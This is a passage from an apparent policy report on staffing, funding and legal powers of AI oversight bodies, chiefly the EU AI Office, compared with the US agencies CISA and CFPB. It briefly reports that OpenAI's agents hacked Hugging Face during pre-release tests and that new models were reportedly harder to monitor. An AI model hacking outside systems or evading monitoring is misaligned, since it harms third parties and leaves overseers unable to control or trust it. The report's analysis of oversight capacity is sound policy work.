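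In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

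Such powers would be hard to enforce because most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might respond by delaying its release there. Deep access is also difficult to write into law, and a company that now helps the testers willingly might provide only the minimum if required to help.

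A right to demand models would not protect the institute itself, either. Protecting it would require a separate provision establishing it in law, and the government has not committed to the right or the provision.

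## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must follow the AI Act's rules on documentation, copyright and safety. Since August 2026 the office has been able to make them hand over information and open their models to testing. The Act set its deadlines in advance, and recruitment has not kept up with them.

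### Powers on a fixed timetable

The European Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the final votes on the AI Act. The office started work on June 16, and the Act entered into force on August 1. Bans on certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people, took effect in February 2025. The duties of general-purpose model developers began in August 2025, but for another year the office could only ask for their cooperation.

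Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with chemical attacks or loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Meta.

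On August 2, 2026, the office gained three main powers, which Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- It can evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, when the information it has is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
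- It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the EU market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

Even the power to request documents requires technical staff, because a lawyer can draft a request but may not be able to judge whether the answers are right.

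### Two years to reach 140 staff

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened the next month, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* says that 60 of them already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the other 80 posts.

That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the office's staff at around 85. Only about 30 of them were working on the AI Act. Transformer reported in September 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Those hires would have brought the total to about 160, but the office had only a little over 140 staff by mid-2026.

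| Date | Whole office | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Not public |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Not public |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 |
| Late July 2026 | Not public | 36 |
| September 2026 | Not public | About 40 |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the mid-2026 figures in a reply to a member of parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By then, a few weeks before the enforcement powers began, the office had reached the size the Commission had announced for its opening day.

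The safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, may have shrunk slightly by late July, when *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people. Some people may have left, or the Commission may have counted differently. In September the New York Times again put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The office's total headcount overstates its capacity to supervise models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, four of which mainly promote or coordinate work on AI in areas such as robotics and health. The other two are the safety unit and a unit for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that these two had a combined 71 staff at the start of August 2026. That was about half of the office. If 36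 of them were in the safety unit, about 35 were in the regulation unit.

Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 20 technical people but probably fewer than 40, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

### The 38 posts announced in July 2026

Two days before the new powers took effect, the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Politis, however, reported that the Commission had advertised contract jobs in the safety and regulation units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027.

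Both reports probably describe the same posts, so most or all of these people had not started work when enforcement began. If the Commission fills every post, the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110. The last recruits could arrive 16 months after the office gained its powers.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the digital omnibus, that expanded the office's responsibilities. It now supervises AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that month that the office planned to hire 53 people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. The 38 posts may be part of those 53. If so, some of the new staff will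 work on the added duties and do little to reduce the existing shortage.

### Redeployed staff and money from existing programs

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department. Like the UK institute, it could start without waiting for a law, because the Commission could move people and money to it. It began with 60 existing employees, but most had experience in EU policy and administration, not in testing AI models. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds in 2024.

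The Commission took the office's initial €46.5 million from its existing budget. Further money has come from broader programs such as the Digital Europe Programme, which supports digital technology across the EU. In 2025 the Commission planned to use €9 million from it for a project to improve the office's ability to evaluate models and monitor compliance, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. Reallocating money and officials is quick, but it takes them away from other work.

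Permanent posts are hard to add because the EU's annual budget sets their number for the whole Commission. Contract agents do not count toward that number, which helps explain why the Commission advertised contract jobs in 2026. But contract agents in Commission departments can generally stay for no more than six years, so by 2033 the AI Office will have to replace those it recruits in 2027.

### Which hiring limits are law

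Transformer's sources blame slow recruitment on low pay, citizenship requirements, the need to balance nationalities, and bureaucracy. Some of these limits come from the EU's Staff Regulations, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend. The Commission could change others itself.

| Limit | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fixed pay grades | Law |
| EU citizenship | Law, although the Commission can grant exceptions |
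| Balance among the 27 nationalities | Mostly custom; the law calls for broad geographical recruitment but forbids reserving jobs for one nationality |
| Selection that takes months | Mostly administrative practice; the law requires a selection process but does not set this length |
| Redeployment in place of new posts | Budget policy |

In 2025 the office advertised jobs at salaries equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000. The top of this range is about three-fifths of the UK institute's highest technical salary, though the difference in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from private companies.

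The citizenship requirement rules out most American, British and Asian researchers. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of AI specialists with EU nationality is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. National governments also need some of these specialists for their own AI authorities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that Brussels and the member states are competing for the same people. That competition could get worse, because in March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act included only eight of the 27 countries.

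Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires a particular distribution of nationalities and thought it more likely that there was "an implicit political desire" for a range of perspectives. A manager could therefore hire two Germans in a row without breaking the law, but might come under pressure to look for candidates from other countries.

The long selection process is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took even longer to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission took about 20 months to announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The safety unit still had no permanent head in September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

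The office has recruited some strong candidates despite these limits. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organization RAND. Simon Möller joined from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute.

### How many supervisors would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain studied the office's projected staff and budget and concluded that both appeared inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

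The size of the gap depends on which units one counts. AI Founders compares the 160 with the 36 people in the safety unit, which implies that the team must more than quadruple. But the regulation unit also takes part in investigations and imposes penalties. If both units are counted, the office would need a little more than twice its present staff. The true gap lies between these two estimates, because the regulation unit also handles rules for AI products that are unrelated to general-purpose models.

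Other estimates suggest that 160 is not excessive. Voss called in 2024 for more than 200 people to implement the Act. IFP's fully equipped version of the US center would have about 150 technical staff. Like the US center, the EU office has to test models, but it also has to build cases that can survive a challenge in court. However, it could reuse some British or American tests and would not need to repeat every evaluation another government had done.

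The office could probably recruit fast enough if it had the posts. It added at least 40 people in the nine months to September 2025. If the two supervisory units reach 110 staff by the end of 2027, they would need to add about 17 a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030, plus replacements for those who leave. Waiting until 2030 is harder to defend, since the Act's enforcement powers already apply and AI models are improving much faster than the office is growing.

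Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, told Bloomberg Law in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* that authorities would need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice also doubted whether the EU had the resources to enforce it.

### The scientific panel and other outside help

The Commission maintains that it has the technical skills it needs. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a Polish member of parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced AI. In her answer, Virkkunen cited the safety unit's technical staff and help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos.

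ENISA can help the AI Office with hacking risks, but the office is also responsible for risks from biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Pisonero Hernández also describes ENISA as supporting the digital department and its cybersecurity unit, which is separate from the AI Office.

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the office, can warn it about systemic risks and can carry out evaluations on its behalf. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

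Outside experts let the office avoid some of its recruitment problems. A professor can advise on a particular model without leaving a university or moving to Brussels, and the office can use specialists it could not keep busy all year. But if each of the 60 experts gave the office 20 days a year, together they would do only about as much work as five or six full-time staff. National authorities can also ask for the experts' help.

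The panel also depends on permanent staff. An expert on biological weapons can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, but the staff have to run the tests and turn the results into evidence for a legal case. The panel is therefore much less useful to an office that lacks engineers.

### The first months of enforcement

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its power to demand information took effect. Developers of models with systemic risks received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, had found the office very cooperative until then and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

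By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

There is no sign yet that the office has used its power to evaluate a model. In November, Pour Demain and two other organizations published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company had used and how its models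 had performed in tests.

Four months without a fine or a published evaluation would not be unusual for the Commission. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

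The office has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. These can help a small team decide where to look, but they are less useful for dangers that nobody outside the developer has noticed.

More staff would not solve every enforcement problem. OpenAI's agents were undergoing pre-release tests when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Act generally exempts such tests. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, this made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced. The Commission could ask OpenAI about the incident, but even a larger office might not have been able to penalize the company.

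### Why AI developers pay no supervisory fee

The Commission can fund its supervision of the largest online platforms through fees instead of its general budget. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), it estimates the annual cost of this supervision and charges it to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. The first round of fees, in late 2023, came to about €45 million, almost as much as the AI Office's entire initial funding. The DSA allows the Commission to spend the money on contract agents and on experts borrowed from national governments.

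The AI Act does not charge developers a fee like the DSA's, although it allows the EU to charge member states for help from the scientific panel. This may be partly because the Commission's 2021 proposal left most enforcement to national authorities, so there was no large central supervisor to fund. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later and could have added a fee too, as they did when negotiating the DSA. Concern that rules would make European companies less competitive may have discouraged them, though that is harder to establish.

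A fee could easily cover the staff that Pour Demain wants. Even at €150,000 a year each, including overhead, 160 supervisors would cost €24 million, about half of what the first DSA fees raised. The Commission could then hire more contract agents without taking money from research or other digital programs. The US Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their products in the same way.

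Copying the DSA's formula would cause problems, however, because its cap depends on net income. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and many AI developers lose money. A charge based on turnover or on the number of advanced models would be more reliable. The Commission would also have to set out its method in the right kind of legal act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had not done this. The court left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the error.

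Some AI developers may already have to pay a fee under the DSA. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must pay the fee if it makes a profit. But the fee pays for supervising ChatGPT as an online service, and the AI Office still needs its own funds to test the models behind it.

A fee would not raise the EU's pay grades or remove the citizenship requirement, and introducing one would require amending the AI Act. Until then, the number of supervisors depends on the EU's ordinary budget. The Commission proposed the next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, in July 2025. That budget will largely determine whether the office can afford 160 supervisors by 2030.

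## The US cybersecurity agency CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the companies that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. It has been established in statute since 2018 and has had access to a special hiring system since 2021, both of which the US center for testing AI models lacks. Even so, CISA took four years to produce a workforce plan. By January 2025 it had about 3,300 employees, but it lost close to a third of them within months.

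### What the 2018 law changed

President Trump signed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act on November 16, 2018. The White House (2018) said the law "redesignates" an existing body, the National Protection and Programs Directorate. Homeland Security had set up the directorate in 2007, so CISA began with staff, programs and budgets built up over more than a decade. It did not have to wait for a first appropriation, as a new agency would.

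The law added few new tasks. A congressional report said the renamed body would carry out "existing authorities" more effectively, according to FEDweek. ExecutiveGov's *CBO* reported that the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that a similar 2016 bill would create no new operating requirements and would not significantly affect the budget.

Most of the changes concerned status and structure. The directorate became an agency with a director, a deputy director, a privacy officer, and required divisions for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. The office that guards federal buildings and the office that handles biometric identification moved elsewhere in the department.

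This inheritance makes CISA hard to compare with agencies that start from nothing. A first-year headcount would consist mostly of the directorate's staff. CISA could also immediately use the directorate's powers, such as the power to issue binding security directives to other civilian agencies. Those agencies reported 28,581 security incidents for fiscal 2019, the year CISA began.

CISA inherited the directorate's problems too. In a 2010 GAO study, fewer than a third of private-sector respondents said they were getting enough usable information about cyber threats. In 2017 GAO made nine recommendations for improving the directorate's incident center, and the department had carried out only three by February 2021.

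### 37 of 94 tasks

GAO's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2021) examined the reorganization, which CISA's leaders planned in three phases. In July 2018, before the law had passed, groups of employees began a 90-day study that produced more than 80 recommendations. Managers then discussed the proposals with over 520 employees and settled on a structure by June 2019. The last phase was a list of tasks to put the plan into effect by the end of 2020.

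By mid-February 2021 the agency had finished 37 of the 94 tasks. Another 42 were past their most recent due dates. Managers had already postponed many of the dates by 60 to 822 days.

| Group of tasks | Finished | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative requirements | 7 | 7 |
| Communication and branding | 4 | 4 |
| Transfer of two offices | 2 | 2 |
| Functions and programs | 11 | 22 |
| Information technology | 2 | 7 |
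| Regional operations | 0 | 2 |
| Administrative services | 0 | 6 |
| Human capital | 0 | 19 |
| Five other groups | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 94 |

CISA had finished all the work on branding and the updates it owed Congress, but none of the 19 human capital tasks, which concerned recruiting and managing staff and made up a third of the remaining work. It had assessed its cybersecurity workforce in 2019, but two years later it was still analyzing which skills it lacked and how to get them.

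CISA had not settled the essential functions of each division, so managers could not say how many people a division needed or which skills to recruit. It had also not finished assigning existing staff to the new structure or issued a memo defining who did what during a cyber incident.

The memo became more urgent in December 2020, when investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in SolarWinds network management software and used it to attack federal agencies. GAO warned that the unfinished reorganization might impair CISA's response to such attacks. It did not find that this had happened, and CISA did issue an emergency directive in December.

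Representatives of critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that the reorganization had also made it harder to work with CISA, because they did not know enough about the new structure. CISA officials had briefed outside groups on the changes but did not think they needed those groups' advice, partly because the law already specified the main features.

Officials attributed the delays mostly to the number of people who had to agree. Congress wanted the structure clarified, and talks with the department's leaders and the White House budget office took longer than planned. Each late decision delayed the tasks that depended on it. The officials thought the pandemic had played a smaller part. The director and deputy director left in November 2020, just before the deadline, and the official in charge of the reorganization had moved to another job.

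In March 2021 CISA declared the last phase over and passed the remaining tasks to its divisions and support offices. It completed a workforce planning strategy in December 2022. It did not show GAO a full set of new due dates until May 2023. The final deadline was December 2023, three years after the original one.

The order in which CISA completed its tasks is more informative than the number it completed, since a branding guide and a workforce plan each count as one task. Its leaders finished the new organization chart long before they had a plan for filling the positions on it, even though the agency already had experienced managers and a budget. A new AI testing body would have to do the same personnel work without experienced managers or a budget already in place.

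### Seven years to build a hiring system

Homeland Security was looking for a better way to hire cybersecurity specialists before CISA existed, and in 2014 Congress allowed it to create its own excepted service for them, outside the standard federal rules on hiring and pay. The department used this authority to create the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS). It issued the regulations in August 2021, according to eCFR's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)* (2021), and launched the system that November.

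The design took seven years largely because officials set out to replace the old personnel system instead of adjusting it. Federal News Network (2023) described a deliberative effort to completely rebuild how the department hired and paid cybersecurity staff. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, defended that choice to Congress in *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (Hysen, 2024). He said that dropping one hiring step or adding a pay grade would not have made the department competitive, but conceded that the launch "took us too long".

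The Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS) changed far more than narrower measures such as direct-hire authority for AI jobs, which took effect within months. Applicants take tests that can include realistic scenarios, and managers can choose from a pool of people who have passed. Salaries depend on the market value of a person's skills, and some recruits can earn as much as the vice president. The department had around 1,500 cybersecurity vacancies when it launched the system and expected the system to suit about 1,000 of them, according to Route Fifty's *DHS Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021).

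| Date | Total hired through CTMS |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 |
| End of September 2022 | 21 |
| April 2023 | About 80 |
| May 2024 | 189 |

The department had hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September 2022. Its September total of 21 hires may overstate its progress by including people who had not started. Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022) reported that in mid-August four people had joined and another 17 had accepted jobs but were still going through background checks, which also adds up to 21.

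These figures show the program growing at a steady pace, although Hysen described its growth as exponential. From the end of September 2022 to May 2024, the department hired about eight people a month through CTMS. At that rate, it would have needed about ten years to fill 1,000 vacancies.

### Where the candidates got stuck

By June 2024 the department had received nearly 25,000 applications through the system. It had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies and more than 1,000 applicants who had passed its tests, but it had hired fewer than 200. Tech Force later had the same problem.

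One cause was a mismatch between applicants and jobs. Many early applicants wanted entry-level work, but the department had only about 75 entry-level posts in the system. A pool of 1,000 qualified people does not help a manager who needs an experienced specialist in a particular field.

The tests also took time. Charles Armstrong, chief information officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), said in 2023 that CTMS involved many interviews and a close examination of each person's skills. He expected it to produce better recruits but said it was "not quite as easy as just hiring a regular employee". The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

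The special authority from Congress changed the hiring rules but kept vetting, so candidates who passed the tests still had to wait. By May 2024 the department had made more than 345 initial offers, and 189 people had started work. Hysen did not say how many of the other 150 or so had declined, dropped out or failed a check, but he acknowledged that security clearances sometimes determined how fast new employees could start.

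Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94 percent, compared with an average of 80 percent in the technology industry. That figure is weak evidence of long-term retention. The system had hired only four people by August 2022, so almost none of its employees could have completed two years by the time he testified.

Meanwhile, CISA was hiring much faster through the ordinary system. Its director, Jen Easterly, told Congress in April 2023 that the agency had hired 516 people the year before (Nextgov/FCW, *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires*, 2023). Most came through the standard federal process. The comparison with CTMS is not entirely fair, because the 516 included people in jobs CTMS did not cover, and CTMS may have brought in specialists who would have refused ordinary federal pay. Easterly said CTMS had produced "extraordinary talent" and that one recruit would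 lead CISA's work against Chinese hackers.

CTMS therefore looks more useful for filling a limited number of senior posts than for staffing a whole agency. A small AI testing center also needs a few senior researchers, but it would probably do better to use an existing hiring authority than to spend years designing its own.

Higher pay at one agency can also draw staff away from others. Kiran Ahuja, who then ran OPM, said that personnel chiefs at other agencies worried about losing staff to Homeland Security. If CISA recruits an analyst from another department, the total number of analysts in government stays the same.

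CTMS is still operating, and its regulations remained in force in July 2026. In November 2025, CISA planned to use it more to hire both junior staff and experienced specialists. That month the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, said it would also hire more people through the system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). ICE had just received a historic increase in funding and had far more money to spend than CISA and the department's technology office, which the system first served. The latest known total is the 189 hires reported in May 2024.

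### Growth before 2025

CISA hired 516 people in a year, but the department's inspector general found that 38 percent of positions in its cybersecurity division were vacant in August 2022. The inspector general concluded that CISA did not have enough staff to carry out its mission.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, said in 2023 that Congress had taken back about $53 million from CISA because it was hiring so slowly. Unspent salary money makes it easier for appropriators to argue that an agency needs less. The agency may then lack the money to hire recruits who are still waiting for a clearance. Garbarino also complained that the department was more than a year late with a report to Congress on how many people CISA needed.

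CISA responded by requesting few new posts in its 2024 budget and focusing on filling existing ones. By January 2025, a little over six years after its creation, it had about 3,300 employees. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026) gives its authorized size as 3,400. If that limit also applied in early 2025, the agency had filled about 97 percent of its posts.

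CISA had nearly finished building up its staff, but that does not prove it was effective. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that the agency was doing much to secure critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

### The losses of 2025

By June 2025, more than a third of CISA's staff had left, including over a dozen senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). Some lost their jobs, and others accepted buyouts or resigned.

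Published figures for CISA's staff losses vary. A letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (August 2026) cites reports that nearly 1,000 people had left or been removed from active service by mid-2025. In June 2026, MeriTalk gave the latest reported workforce as 2,389 people, down 28 percent from January 2025. Daily Security Review put it at about 2,200, down one-third. Part of the difference may come from people who had stopped working but were still on the payroll.

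The reasons were largely political. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associated CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Republicans had also complained for years that the agency's work against online election disinformation singled out conservatives and infringed on free speech.

The cuts went far beyond election work. The regional advisers who help local utilities and companies were among the hardest hit, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The division that worked with universities lost much of its staff. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, also abolished a council through which the agency had worked with industry.

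CISA was therefore short of people when AI models with strong hacking abilities appeared in 2026. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Axios that CISA would normally help explain such a threat to policymakers but lacked "the bench strength". An industry source said companies no longer knew who at the agency should receive information about threats. Partners had made a similar complaint in 2021, but the cause then was an unfinished reorganization.

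### Similar vacancy rates, opposite causes

In November 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told staff that about 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant. The cybersecurity division had a similar vacancy rate of 38 percent in 2022, although the two figures cover different parts of the agency.

In 2022 CISA was growing but had more funded posts than it could fill. Better workforce planning and faster clearances would have helped. By mid-2025 nearly 1,000 employees had left, equal to about two years of hiring at the 2022 pace, and faster recruitment could not have prevented those departures. Headcounts from several dates are needed to distinguish an agency that is slow to hire from one that its own government is shrinking, because both can have the same vacancy rate.

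The 2018 law gave CISA little protection against staff cuts. None of the key requirements that GAO lists sets a minimum number of employees, so the administration could keep the three required divisions on the organization chart while their staff left. The agency has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. The bills to write the US center for testing AI models into law would likewise keep the center in existence without protecting its size.

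### Rebuilding and further cuts

The administration started to change course in November 2025, when Gottumukkala wrote a memo calling for new hiring by the end of fiscal 2026 because of the risk of a conflict with China. In March 2026 his successor, Nick Andersen, announced plans to recruit more than 300 people. By June the target was 329, with about 180 tentative offers due that month, according to MeriTalk.

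The new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, went further that month and told lawmakers that CISA needed about 600 new employees. He called the agency "about half-staffed", but adding 600 people to its workforce of 2,389 would bring it to about 3,000, so it already had about four-fifths of the staff he said it needed.

In September, six months after Andersen's announcement, about 250 recruits with tentative offers still had no start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). They were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, 2026). Andersen's top priority was to fill vacancies in the three operational divisions, but he also wanted more people in the overworked support offices, whose work includes handling clearances. If those offices are contributing to the wait, it would make sense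 to staff them first.

Homeland Security's funding lapse in 2026 also made hiring harder. While CISA was recruiting, the White House was asking Congress to shrink it again. The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut up to $707 million and 766 full-time staff, according to Axios. Walkinshaw's letter refers to nearly 900 positions. Both figures may be right if the first counts full-time equivalents and the second counts positions.

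Many of the posts on the list may already be empty, in which case eliminating them would not force anyone out. But without those posts, CISA could not replace the people it lost in 2025. Candidates with other offers also have reason to hesitate when the administration is proposing to fund fewer jobs at the agency.

Mullin expected the rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. According to The Record, he said full-scale hiring could not begin until the confirmation. The first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months without a vote. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir.

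At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised senators an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). When Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported the loss of 1,000 people and $385 million, he declined to comment on the agency's condition because he did not work there (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). The same day, a Democratic and a Republican senator said they planned to place holds on his nomination, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

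If the Senate adjourns in December without confirming LoSapio, Trump will have to nominate him again in 2027, when Democrats control the chamber (Matishak and Smalley, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*). Even if the Senate confirmed him that January, Mullin's 12 months would end in January 2028, three years after the losses began. If CISA hired all 600 recruits and lost no one else, it would still have about 300 fewer people than in January 2025.

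## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer financial products. Congress created it on July 21, 2010, in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis. Its staff grew from 58 in late 2010 to 1,335 three years later, much faster than the AI testing bodies have grown. It did not depend on yearly appropriations, and it could pay more than most federal agencies. But between January 2025 and July 2026, it lost almost 40 percent of its staff.

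### From 58 employees to 1,335

| Date | Time since the law | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | 2–5 months | 58 |
| July 2011 | 1 year | Almost 500 |
| September 2011 | 14 months | 663 |
| June 2012 | 23 months | 889 |
| September 2012 | 26 months | 970 |
| September 2013 | 38 months | 1,335 |

The later figures agree with the bureau's own reports. CFPB's *CFO update for the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2013* (2013) gives 1,335 employees at year-end. HousingWire, a trade publication, took both the figure of 663 and a count of 1,014 for November 2012 from the bureau's report to Congress. The date of the starting figure is less certain. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Staffing Up 2200% Over Two Years as Young Agency Ramps Up* (2014) dates the 58 employees to the beginning of fiscal 2011, in October 2010. The same publication's earlier *CFPB Staff Levels Jump 46 Percent, Bureau's Financial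 Report Reveals* (2012) refers only to the first quarter, which ended in December.

Even this agency grew more slowly than its managers had planned. In mid-2011 they expected it to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012, but in November 2012 it was about 15 percent short. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FY 2013 financial report showcases CFPB's growth* (2013), the bureau was still below its planned full size in September 2013. Still, it had reached about three-quarters of its 2024 size of 1,758 employees in a little over three years.

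### Money from the Federal Reserve

The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much it needs and requests that sum. The Federal Reserve must transfer it, up to a yearly cap, and has no say in how the bureau spends it.

Dodd-Frank capped the bureau's funding at a percentage of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion. The bureau could draw 10 percent of that amount in fiscal 2011, 11 percent in 2012 and 12 percent from 2013, with later increases for rising employment costs. FinTech Futures' *CFPB Expands Employees, Budget in FY 2014* (2014) gives the sums the bureau requested in 2012 and 2013.

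| Fiscal year | Cap | Money drawn | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $498 million | $162 million | 32% |
| 2012 | $548 million | $343 million | 63% |
| 2013 | $598 million | $518 million | 87% |

The CFPB received its first transfer, of $18.4 million, on August 12, 2010, according to its records. That was 22 days after the president signed the law. Congress did not finish its fiscal 2011 spending bills until April 2011, so a new agency that relied on them could have waited almost nine months.

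The bureau also avoids two later steps in the usual process, in which the White House budget office apportions an agency's money and unspent money expires. In fiscal 2013 the bureau spent or committed about $539 million, more than it drew that year, by using money it had saved. Congress had authorized up to $200 million a year in extra appropriations through 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012), but the bureau never asked for any.

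The bureau spent much of its early money on outside suppliers and other agencies. Pay and benefits were $192 million in fiscal 2013, about 36 percent of spending, compared with 64 percent in 2024. The bureau could therefore buy administrative services while it was still recruiting.

### A year inside the Treasury

The Treasury Department began preparing for the new bureau before the law passed. In May 2010 it commissioned a study of earlier federal mergers and start-ups, and in July its officials drew up a plan for the bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, led the work as a special adviser to the Treasury secretary.

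The secretary chose July 21, 2011, as the date on which seven agencies would hand over their consumer finance powers. This gave the bureau a year to prepare. CFPB's *Developing our human capital* (2011) describes the main steps:

- **October 2010:** The bureau set up a personnel team.
- **December 2010:** It chose its payroll and personnel systems.
- **January 2011:** It settled its organizational structure.
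- **February 2011:** The systems started running, and the bureau gained its own authority to hire.
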